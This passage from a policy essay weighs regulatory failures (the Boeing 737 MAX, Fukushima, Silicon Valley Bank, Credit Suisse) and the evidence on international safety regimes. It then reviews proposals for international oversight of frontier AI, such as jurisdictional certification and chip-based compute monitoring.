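Other countries can tolerate American delays over Basel III as long as they trust American supervisors to keep big banks sound in the meantime. This trust matters even more in aviation, because few countries could check an airliner's design themselves. But regulators with good reputations have failed in Japan before the Fukushima disaster, in the United States before two air crashes and a bank run, and arguably in Switzerland before the collapse of Credit Suisse.

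### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. A manufacturer that changes an approved design has to show that the changed parts, and anything they affect, meet the FAA's rules, but it doesn't have to reassess the rest. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down.

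MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed it down, and could do so again each time the pilots brought it back up. Boeing expected pilots to cope, although most of them didn't know the software existed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.

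Boeing employees also did much of the FAA's checking. American law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's engineers to confirm on its behalf that a design complies. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the MAX's certification to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing pays and promotes the engineers who do this work for the FAA. In 2016 one of them raised concerns within Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and faulty sensor data, but he didn't pass them on to the FAA.

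The FAA later asked a team of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to review the certification. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The FAA's Boeing office was short of specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience with key parts of the aircraft. Boeing had also made MCAS much more powerful during development without updating all the safety documents. The review did not condemn delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use.

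The House report went further and blamed regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the industry it oversees. It cited several cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the basic criticism doesn't rest on the House report alone, because the international team also found weak oversight and signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA.

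Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the 737 MAX's certification had followed the rules. They may well have been right, which would be more worrying than a violation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that complex systems can interact in ways the rule-writers did not foresee, so an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

### Between the two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond to the fault, and EASA, its EU counterpart, endorsed it the same day. EASA had approved the MAX in 2017 after concentrating on features it knew were new, such as the engines and cockpit displays. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says nobody had adequately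 pointed out to it that MCAS was new or critical.

In December FAA staff estimated that, without a fix, the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The risk during the months a grounding would have covered was much smaller, because the FAA expected Boeing to fix the software by July 2019 and only a few hundred of the aircraft were flying. Fifteen crashes in 144,000 aircraft-years is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Flying 350 aircraft for seven months adds up to about 200 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the fix was roughly 2%.

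The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. If only 90 did, the chance would be close to 20%. The FAA had little basis for assuming such a high rate, and it hadn't seen the test pilot's result, which suggested the rate would be lower.

Prejudice may have played a part too. The EU had banned Lion Air from 2007 to 2016, and the airline had a reputation for hiring inexperienced pilots. In February 2019 FAA officials told the House committee's leaders that the crash was a "one-off" and put most of the blame on the crew, although the captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s. Lists of unsafe airlines and weak authorities direct suspicion at countries like Indonesia, which in this case made it easier to overlook the FAA's mistake.

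On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. As the emergency procedure required, the pilots had switched off the system that MCAS was using to push the nose down, but they could not regain control.

### Other countries ground the MAX first

The next day, China ordered its airlines to ground all 96 of their MAX 8s by 6 p.m. Its regulator cited the similarity between the crashes and a principle of "zero-tolerance for safety hazards", according to China Daily. Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019) reports that Indonesia also halted flights. That same day, the FAA told foreign authorities that it had no data to justify any action.

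EASA, Britain, Australia and Singapore were among those that suspended MAX flights by 12 March. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said there was still "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". On 13 March Canada grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed at 3pm. Boeing had shown the agency that data from the two flights matched, and that a part from the wreckage was in the position in which MCAS can operate.

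The FAA's defence is that it waited for evidence. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later accepted that the agency had been seeking better data and had not overridden its own staff, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. But two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months were already strong evidence, and wrongly leaving it in service would do far more harm than wrongly grounding it. Australia and most of Europe grounded the aircraft, as China did, so even if China's trade dispute with the United States influenced its decision, that would not explain the others.

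### Europe starts from scratch

Since a 2011 agreement with the United States, EASA had been doing less and less of its own checking on American designs. It now insisted on certifying Boeing's changes without delegating any of the work to the FAA, and on a broader review of safety-critical systems. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, called the demand for a broader review "not very popular with our American colleagues" in AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019).

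The work took more than 20 months and included EASA's own flight tests. EASA found that damage to one bundle of wires could also force the nose down, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated. It also got Boeing to agree to improve the angle sensors on later aircraft and refit existing ones.

EASA cleared the MAX in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. Its final directive was nearly identical to the FAA's, with two differences, according to Aviation Today (2021). One was that EASA let pilots disable a control column alarm that could distract them if it went off falsely. The similarity partly reflects EASA's influence, because it had worked with the FAA, Canada and Brazil while they settled the changes. China did not clear the plane until December 2021.

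Ky told the European Parliament that EASA would keep doing more of its own checks on American designs. Those checks will be limited, because he had also said that a staff of 800 could not examine every software analysis that manufacturers produce. EASA can choose the most critical systems, but somebody has to tell it which they are. A small country without any aircraft designers can do even less, so it is protected mostly by EASA's reduced trust in the FAA. Claims Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX to Fly Again in Europe, Angering Some Crash Relatives* (2021) predicted that the change in relations between regulators would last.

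### Japan and the advice of 2007

Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although the Convention on Nuclear Safety calls for keeping the two jobs apart. In June 2007, at Japan's request, an IAEA team spent six days in Tokyo reviewing the country's regulators. Eco-Business' *Japan's nuclear regulatory reform may be easier said than done* reports that the team found the responsibilities of NISA and a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, "seem intertwined". The team recommended clarifying them, but nothing substantial followed.

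The IAEA's 2007 warning to Japan was less clear than The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) made it sound after the disaster, when it wrote that the IAEA had given the same advice about independence. The 2007 team treated NISA as independent in practice and suggested that the law make this plainer. The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* mentions that the team also praised Japan for improving its legal framework, so a minister who opposed change could have cited the report in support.

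On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which held 900 hours of hearings and reported in 2012. It found that the relationship between the nuclear regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, amounted to regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

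The commission had good evidence for this. NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk but did not order it to act. The commission called the accident "manmade" but, as quoted in beSpacific's *Report*, it traced the causes to organisations and regulation rather than to the competence of particular people. Sacking a few officials would therefore not have been enough. In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator outside the ministry.

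No foreign government had pressed Japan to follow the IAEA's advice. Other countries could not refuse to recognise a certificate or stop flights, as they can in aviation. The IAEA could not insist on a follow-up visit, and Japan had not asked for one before the disaster. Progress was uneven even afterwards. The Phys.org article *IAEA* (2016) reports that when an IAEA team told Japan in 2016 to strengthen its inspections, a Japanese regulator admitted that the 2007 team had raised the same issue and Japan had never acted.

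### Silicon Valley Bank

In 2018 the US Congress eased the rules for many banks with less than $250 billion in assets, and the Federal Reserve then exempted a number of them from Basel III's 30-day liquidity standard. One was Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California, which had about $210 billion in assets. The Basel standards are meant for internationally active banks, so the United States could exempt a regional bank and still say it was following them.

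SVB took deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and planned to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. By the following morning they had asked for another $100 billion, and California closed the bank.

The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, estimated that under the earlier rules SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and 17% short by February. Supervisors would then have had a clear breach to act on. But the standard assumes that ordinary companies withdraw at most 40% of their deposits in 30 days, and SVB was about to lose more than 80% of its deposits in two days. It also had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to keep until they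 matured, nearly as much as its capital. The Basel standard would not have made it count those losses against its capital.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. According to the Federal Reserve's review, supervisors were too slow to force the bank to fix the problems, partly because their leaders had encouraged a less assertive approach. Michael Barr, who led the review, already wanted tougher rules, so he had some reason to stress this, but the unresolved warnings are still strong evidence that supervisors acted too slowly.

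Depositors abroad fared differently depending on what their own authorities had done. British supervisors had required SVB to turn its London branch into a subsidiary in 2022. When the parent failed, the Bank of England arranged for HSBC to buy the subsidiary for £1, and its depositors lost nothing. The American government guaranteed all SVB deposits in the United States but not those at its branch in the Cayman Islands, many of which belonged to Asian investment funds.

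### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse had no such exemption from the international standards, and it met them. At the end of 2022 its highest-quality capital was 14.1% of risk-weighted assets, and its liquid assets were well above the Basel minimum. Yet customers had withdrawn 138 billion francs in the previous three months. On 15 March 2023 the Swiss regulator, FINMA, and the Swiss central bank said that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later the government arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to take over Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs, with public financial support.

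Customers had lost confidence in Credit Suisse after years of scandals and losses, including about $5.5 billion on a single client, the investment firm Archegos, in 2021. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, knew about the bad management and had completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012. It could not impose fines, and asked for that power after the collapse. But its lack of power only partly excuses it, since a Swiss parliamentary inquiry in 2024 criticised FINMA for a 2017 concession that made the parent company's capital look stronger than it was.

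In its review of the 2023 bank failures, the Basel Committee placed primary responsibility on the banks' boards and managers. It also said supervisors should act earlier and examine a bank's business model and governance as well as its ratios. This advice is sensible, but the Committee's reviews of its members cover only their rules, so they could not have caught either failure.

American and British authorities had fined Credit Suisse several times, for offences that included helping Americans evade tax, but let it keep its licences. Expelling it would have been drastic and might have started a run on the bank.

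### Did the power to refuse help?

In each case, someone saw part of the danger months or years before the harm, but the information did not always reach people who could act on it. Concerns about MCAS stayed inside Boeing, so foreign regulators had little chance of preventing the Lion Air crash. SVB's examiners and FINMA knew about serious faults but did not get them fixed. Regulatory capture alone does not explain these failures, since Congress chose to loosen the rules for banks like SVB and FINMA lacked some of the powers it needed.

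In aviation, other countries' refusal to rely on the home regulator worked as a safeguard, but it came late. China grounded the MAX one day after the second crash and 133 days after the first. The groundings may have prevented a third crash, and they probably hurried the FAA, which was almost alone in still letting the plane fly by the time it acted. No major authority broke with the FAA in the months between the crashes, when doing so could have saved the people on the Ethiopian flight. These authorities had the FAA's directive and reputation to go on, but no analysis of their own.

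Britain's treatment of SVB worked better because British supervisors required a British subsidiary before there was any sign of a run, so it did not depend on anyone spotting an American mistake. The closest equivalent in aviation is EASA's decision to check the most critical American systems itself. Both precautions cost money even when the home regulator does its job well, and both require the host country to have its own experts. That expertise also matters for frontier AI because so many of its developers are American. Host countries can also go too far, because a parent bank may run out of cash sooner if each of them locks up money locally.

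## Have these regimes made the world safer?

The five years from 2018 to 2022 were safer for airline passengers than any earlier period, despite the two 737 MAX crashes. A list of regulatory failures is therefore a poor way to judge a regime, because it leaves out the crashes and bank runs that never happened. It would be just as poor a judgment to credit ICAO with every safe landing since 1944.

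### Why it is hard to tell

Hardly any countries are outside these regimes, so it is hard to measure their effect on safety by comparing members with similar non-members. Nearly every country with an airline belongs to ICAO, and Iran is unusual in running a nuclear power station without having joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

Researchers can compare the years before and after a rule, but engineers were improving jet engines, flight simulators and collision warnings in the same decades. They can also compare countries that follow the standards closely with countries that don't, but those that do tend to be richer, with newer aircraft and better hospitals, so they would probably have fewer deaths anyway.

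Disasters are also too rare to reveal much about any one country. ICAO counted 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures in 2025. A country with 50,000 flights a year and ten times that accident rate would have a fatal accident about once every 18 years on average, and a better than even chance of going a decade without one.

### What does compliance prove?

Compliance is easier to measure than safety, so international bodies often report it instead. Political scientists and lawyers have argued since the 1990s about what compliance proves.

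Chayes and Chayes argued in *On compliance* (1993) that nobody can verify empirically how well states comply with their agreements in general. They thought most breaches came from unclear treaties, governments unable to do what they had promised, or social and economic changes outside a government's control. If so, threats are mostly ineffective, and it makes more sense to clarify the rules, send money and experts, and make each country's conduct visible to the others.

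Three years later, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states choose which treaties to sign and tend to choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. A high rate of compliance may therefore only mean that the rules are undemanding. The important measure is the "depth of cooperation", the difference between what a treaty requires and what states would have done without it.

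They illustrated this with a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. If the countries agree to cut tariffs by 5%, neither gains much from cheating, and the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to deter it. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so deterring it requires longer punishments. In the model, even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

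The real cases that Downs and colleagues studied fit their model fairly well. The first American-Soviet agreement to limit nuclear missiles froze land-based launchers at the number the two sides already had or were building. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. When governments agreed to much freer trade in the 1990s, they also made it harder for a country to block a ruling against it. But Downs and colleagues admitted that some arms treaties had made deep cuts with little enforcement, and that their argument fails if governments seldom have much to gain by cheating.

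The four regimes offer evidence for both sides. Many African governments have good aviation laws but too few inspectors, which looks like a lack of capacity. The EU has plenty of bank supervisors, so its exemption for derivatives was a choice. The nuclear safety convention fits the 1996 argument best, because its members answer nearly all of one another's questions on time but refused the Swiss amendment, which would have cost them money. Compliance doesn't measure safety in any of these cases, so the evidence has to come from crashes, crises and deaths.

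### Aviation's long improvement

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the risk that a passenger boarding a commercial flight will die in an accident or attack. The first two columns are from MIT News' *Study*, and the third is calculated from them.

| Period | Deaths per boarding | Times safer than the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 |
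| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 |

ICAO has tried to estimate what difference its audits have made since 1999. It took the lowest annual fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999, applied it to the traffic of later years, and found that far fewer fatal accidents had happened than this rate projected. ICAO credits technology and other safety measures as well as its audits.

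The projection assumes that flying would have stopped getting safer in 1999, which is hard to believe when it had been getting safer for decades. If the risk per boarding had kept falling at the pace of the 1970s to the 1990s, it would have reached about 1 in 8 million by 2018–2022, by a rough estimate from MIT's figures. The actual risk was 1 in 13.7 million, about 40% lower, whereas holding the risk at its 1990s level would suggest a reduction of about 90%. The audits explain at most part of the 40%, because better cockpit warnings, better training and other changes also contributed.

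The recent figures are noisier. ICAO's rate for aircraft above 5,700 kg was 3.0 accidents per million departures in 2014 (Jackman, 2016, *Accidents, Fatalities Down in 2015*). It had fallen to 1.87 by 2023, then rose to 2.56 in 2024 (both figures from ICAO, 2025) and fell to 2.2 in 2025. Deaths rose from 72 in 2023 to 296 in 2024 and 387 in 2025. A single Air India crash accounted for 260 of the 2025 deaths, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

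It is unclear whether fatal aviation accidents rose or fell in 2025. ICAO counted four, down from ten the year before, while IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight, up from seven. The two organisations define accidents and flights differently, and with numbers this small, those differences determine whether the count rises or falls. The number of crashes in a single year is mostly luck, so it is a poor measure of aviation policy.

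### Do better audit scores mean fewer deaths?

The most direct evidence comes from comparing countries. Spence (2013), in *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, a master's thesis at Purdue University, found that states that complied more with ICAO standards had lower airline fatality rates. The result was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its airline industry. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, used a regression suited to counts of rare events and again found a relationship between compliance and fatality rates, but also found that fatality rates varied with GDP and population. ICAO had reported in 2011 that audit scores correlated with accident rates, as the Flight Safety Foundation noted at the time.

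This is better evidence than exists for the other regimes, but it is still a correlation. A government that hires good inspectors probably also builds good runways and has courts that work, and a study can't adjust for every such factor. We also can't tell from the correlation what would happen if a badly run authority improved its score by 20 points.

Canada's ICAO audit score fell from 95% in 2005 to 65.1% in 2023, below the world average, according to Transport Canada's *Deputy Minister's appearance at the Committee of the Whole* (2025). ICAO found no significant safety concerns there, and Transport Canada's *International Civil Aviation Organization Audit 2023* says accident statistics still put Canada among the safest countries. The ministry has an interest in emphasizing those statistics, but Barnett and Reig Torra also put Canada in their safest group. The data so far don't show whether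 the score reflects a decline that hasn't yet caused a crash or measures paperwork that matters less in a country with experienced airlines.

ICAO also argues that repeated audits improve oversight. In the 89 cases in which a state had a second audit between 2014 and 2024, the score rose in 50, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. That is a weak tendency to improve, and the states aren't a random sample, because ICAO plans its audits partly by risk.

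Air safety still varies greatly between countries. In MIT's third group, which covers most of Africa and much of Asia and Latin America, a passenger was 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding in 2018–2022 as in the first group. That figure is a little too high as a measure of the gap, because the researchers grouped countries by their safety records. But all these countries have had the same ICAO standards for decades, so much of what keeps passengers safe in a first-group country such as Japan must be something other than the standards.

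### Bank capital softens crises but may not prevent them

There is more data on bank crises than on reactor accidents, because bank crises are more common and banks publish accounts. In *Bank Capital Redux* (2021), Òscar Jordà, Björn Richter, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor assembled bank balance sheets from 17 rich countries going back to 1870 to test whether countries whose banks had more capital, relative to total assets, were less likely to have a crisis. They found no such link, and rapid growth in lending was a much better warning sign.

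Once a crisis had started, countries with better capitalised banks recovered faster, because their banks could absorb losses and keep lending.

The first result doesn't prove that capital is useless for prevention. Investors may insist on more capital when they think banks are taking bigger risks, and those banks will then fail about as often as cautious banks with less capital. The study also can't show what the Basel Committee added, because it looks at capital regardless of who required it, and most of its data come from before the first Basel accord in 1988.

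In *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, Patricia Jackson and colleagues (1999) reported that the average risk-weighted capital ratio at large banks in the Group of Ten rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. They couldn't say how much of the rise was due to the Basel accord, since investors were also pressing banks to hold more capital. Ten years later, banks with respectable ratios started to fail.

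The Basel Committee evaluated its post-2008 reforms in December 2022. It concluded that banks had become more resilient, that banks with low ratios at the outset had raised them most, and that there was little sign of damage to lending. These conclusions are plausible, but banks with unusually low ratios tend to move back towards the average even without new rules. In the one big shock of the period, COVID-19, governments also gave enormous support to the companies and households that owed banks money. The Committee was also assessing its own reforms, and Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse collapsed three months after the evaluation.

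The most discouraging study, *Basel Core Principles and Bank Risk* (Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache, 2010), compared IMF and World Bank grades for how well countries follow the Committee's principles for supervision with the soundness of over 3,000 banks in 86 countries. It measured soundness by how far a bank's returns would have to fall, relative to their usual swings, to wipe out its capital. Neither the overall grade nor its parts were reliably linked to soundness. Perhaps the assessors reward good laws over good supervisors, or perhaps banks score well on the soundness measure until just before a crisis, as many did in 2006. Either way, the banking regime lacks the evidence Spence found for aviation that countries with better grades have better outcomes.

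### Three nuclear accidents

Power reactors had run for roughly 8,000 reactor-years when the Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect in 1996, and have run for about 13,000 since. Of the three best-known accidents, two happened before the convention (Three Mile Island and Chernobyl) and one after it (Fukushima). The rate of these accidents fell from one per 4,000 reactor-years to one per 13,000, which looks like a big success.

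The improvement could easily be due to chance. If the true risk had stayed the same throughout, at least two of the three accidents would fall in the earlier period about one time in three. The improvement also disappears if one counts reactors instead of accidents, because three reactors melted down at Fukushima, which makes the later rate about one per 4,300 reactor-years.

Major nuclear accidents are too few to show a trend, so *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette, 2017) also counted smaller ones. Accidents that cost more than $20 million became less frequent per reactor from the 1970s on, with a clear drop after Chernobyl. This is the best sign that nuclear safety improved, though the study can't separate the effect of the treaties from that of national rules, operators' associations or better equipment. It also found that Chernobyl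 and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the 173 other accidents combined. The decline in smaller accidents is welcome, but most of the harm comes from large ones, which are too rare for anyone to measure their frequency.

Evaluations of the convention have mostly relied on its members' opinions. In April 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that most members believed the convention had strengthened safety worldwide. It also recommended measuring progress with performance indicators, which the convention lacked. Eleven months later, reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan, which had been a member from the start.

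### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

COVID-19 tested every country at roughly the same time, so it should have been an ideal check on whether preparedness scores predict how well countries handle a pandemic. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and two partner organisations, ranked the United States first, but by May 2022 the country had reported a million COVID-19 deaths.

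Najmul Haider and colleagues (2020) compared deaths per million up to July 2020 with that index and with the scores from WHO's Joint External Evaluations. Countries with higher scores had reported more deaths, although the correlations were weak (0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the evaluations). The share of people over 65 predicted deaths much better. Countries with good scores tend to have older populations and more foreign visitors, and they are better at identifying causes of death, so the correlations don't show that preparedness increases deaths.

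Undercounting is a serious problem here. WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number normally expected, while governments had reported 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19. For India alone, WHO estimated 4.7 million against about 480,000 reported, and the Indian government rejected WHO's method. In many poor countries most deaths go unregistered, so every estimate relies on a statistical model.

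The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) tried to correct for this in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, which covered 177 countries up to September 2021. They estimated infections instead of relying on reported cases, and adjusted for factors such as age and income. Preparedness scores still had no meaningful link with infections or with the share of infected people who died. Higher trust in government and in other people was more clearly linked to fewer infections.

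After adjusting excess deaths for age and allowing for income, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found instead that countries with higher index scores did better. The result held with excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, but not with those from WHO or The Economist. It is weak evidence because it depends on which model is used to estimate uncounted deaths.

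None of these studies tests the International Health Regulations directly. A score records whether a country has laboratories and plans, but doesn't measure whether its leaders will use them. There is a little evidence on how quickly outbreaks are discovered and announced, which is closer to what the Regulations are for. Emily Chan and colleagues (2010) examined outbreaks that WHO had verified from 1996 to 2009 and found that both discovery and announcement became faster over the period. The trend began well before the current Regulations took effect in 2007, and the internet surely contributed a lot to it.

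### Ranking the evidence

The case is strongest for aviation. Flying has become much safer, safety improved somewhat more than the earlier trend implied after audits began, and countries that follow the standards more closely have fewer deaths. Each of these can be explained without ICAO, but it would be a bit of a coincidence if ICAO had contributed to none of them.

Banking comes second, even though its studies are better than aviation's. They give decent evidence that capital limits the damage from a crisis, and the Basel Committee probably got banks to hold more capital. But the studies give very little evidence that the regime prevents crises.

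Health is third. There are many studies, but they disagree, nearly all concern one pandemic, and most measure preparedness rather than the effects of the reporting rules. Those rules might have done some good that doesn't show up in the death figures.

Nuclear safety ranks last. Either a very good regime or a fairly useless one could have produced the record since 1996, so the ranking doesn't mean that the regime has failed.

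## Who proposes this model for frontier AI, and what exists so far?

The most detailed proposal for international oversight of frontier AI borrows mainly from aviation, the regime with the best evidence behind it. Other proposals copy the IAEA or the bodies that oversee finance. None of the proposed organisations exists yet, but some governments can already fine AI developers or keep a model off the market.

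### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries whose laws meet an international standard and whose regulators can reliably enforce those laws. AI companies would still answer to their national regulators. This approach, called jurisdictional certification, draws on ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

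ICAO publishes audit scores and leaves the FAA and the EU to decide how to respond. The IAIO's verdicts would matter more, because certified countries would restrict trade with uncertified ones. They would refuse to import products made using AI from an uncertified country and could also stop exporting advanced chips to that country.

Suppose Canada and Mexico have certificates and Brazil does not. A Brazilian company trains a model, and a Mexican carmaker uses it to design brakes. Canada would turn the cars away, although Mexico itself is certified. The carmaker would probably switch to a model from a certified country, and the Brazilian developer would then have a strong reason to ask its government for better regulation. (Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.)

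In a stricter version, a country could get a certificate only if it had written these trade restrictions into its own law. Punishing another country normally means losing some trade with it, so each government hopes another will do it. Under the stricter rule, a government that kept buying from Brazil would risk its own certificate. But fewer countries might join at the start, and if one large market left, others might follow.

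The standard itself could require each country to license three things:

- models trained with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, whose developers would tell the regulator beforehand about their data, hardware and training methods
- companies that train models on a large scale, which would have to show that their systems are secure
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies

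These numbers were only examples, and Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the first one as training became more efficient. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times as many operations, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

National regulators would inspect companies, partly to protect secrets. An international inspector who examined a leading company's training methods might pass them on to a rival country, or a hacker might steal them from the inspector's files. A country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, which goes further than anything ICAO does, but the country would still have to impose any penalties itself.

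Secrecy would also make it harder to write the standards. To set a sensible threshold, the IAIO would need to know how much the latest methods can achieve with a given amount of computing power. A government might recommend a threshold without explaining why, much as intelligence services share conclusions with the IAEA but hide their sources. Trager and colleagues concede that such advice would be less persuasive to other countries.

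They also saw that the major powers disagree more about AI than about aviation or nuclear power. They therefore suggested that the IAIO could be a private non-profit outside the UN, that its board might reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, and that a small group of countries could start it. They wanted a summit to set milestones for agreeing the structure within six months, and cited the Chicago conference as a precedent for reaching agreement quickly. More than three years later, no summit has created the IAIO.

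The proposal is clearer about incentives than most, but it offers thin evidence that its models work. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite enormous growth in traffic, but flying became safer for many reasons besides ICAO. They also note that the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has declined.

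Proponents have a stronger case under trade law. World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict trade to protect safety, as long as the restriction is necessary and does not discriminate arbitrarily. A country would find it easier to show that its restriction meets these conditions if it followed an agreed international standard than if it made up its own test.

### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for an international agency like the IAEA that could inspect the most advanced AI projects. Trager and colleagues doubted that this would work. They noted that the IAEA's full inspections exempt the nuclear powers, and they considered the UN Security Council, which deals with breaches, too political and probably too slow for AI.

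*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divided the work among four possible bodies. One would assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, another would spread access to the technology, and a third would bring researchers together to work on safety. Only the fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, resembles the regimes in aviation and nuclear power. It would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues left open how to persuade countries to take part. Three of them, including Trager and Ho, also worked on the IAIO proposal, which would use trade restrictions to do that.

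Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national regulation, backed by a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could not import the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified its regulation. Like the IAEA, the agency would both promote the technology and check for misuse.

The agency would grow out of the existing network of national AI institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and develop evaluation methods. The institutes would first run tests together and then agree on safeguards. Later they would try out inspections of data centres and monitor whether countries followed the safeguards.

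National auditors would also need a way to find secret training runs. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that takes too long to answer may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

Chips are attractive for this purpose because few companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas internationally controlled nuclear goods have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. His scheme assumes that the best models will keep needing vast amounts of computing power, and he says big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for it.

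*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the comparison say that AI is general-purpose, hard to detect because it is digital, and developed by private companies. They also say that its progress is fast and unpredictable, and that experts disagree about its dangers.

Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful. It gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry between states, shows which approaches failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her defence is fairly modest, since she agrees that copying a policy directly would require a much closer similarity. She also selected works that draw recommendations from nuclear history, so her sample leans towards people who already found the comparison helpful.

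One failure she discusses is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. According to a study in her review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it believed the plan would preserve American dominance, and rivals won't see such arrangements for AI as fair either. This precedent poses a problem for proposals that put the United States in charge.

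### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a US-led international forum on AI. OpenAI published a fuller plan, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September, shortly before Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council and Chinese president Xi Jinping was due to visit the White House. Several industry leaders had also called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts To* (2026).

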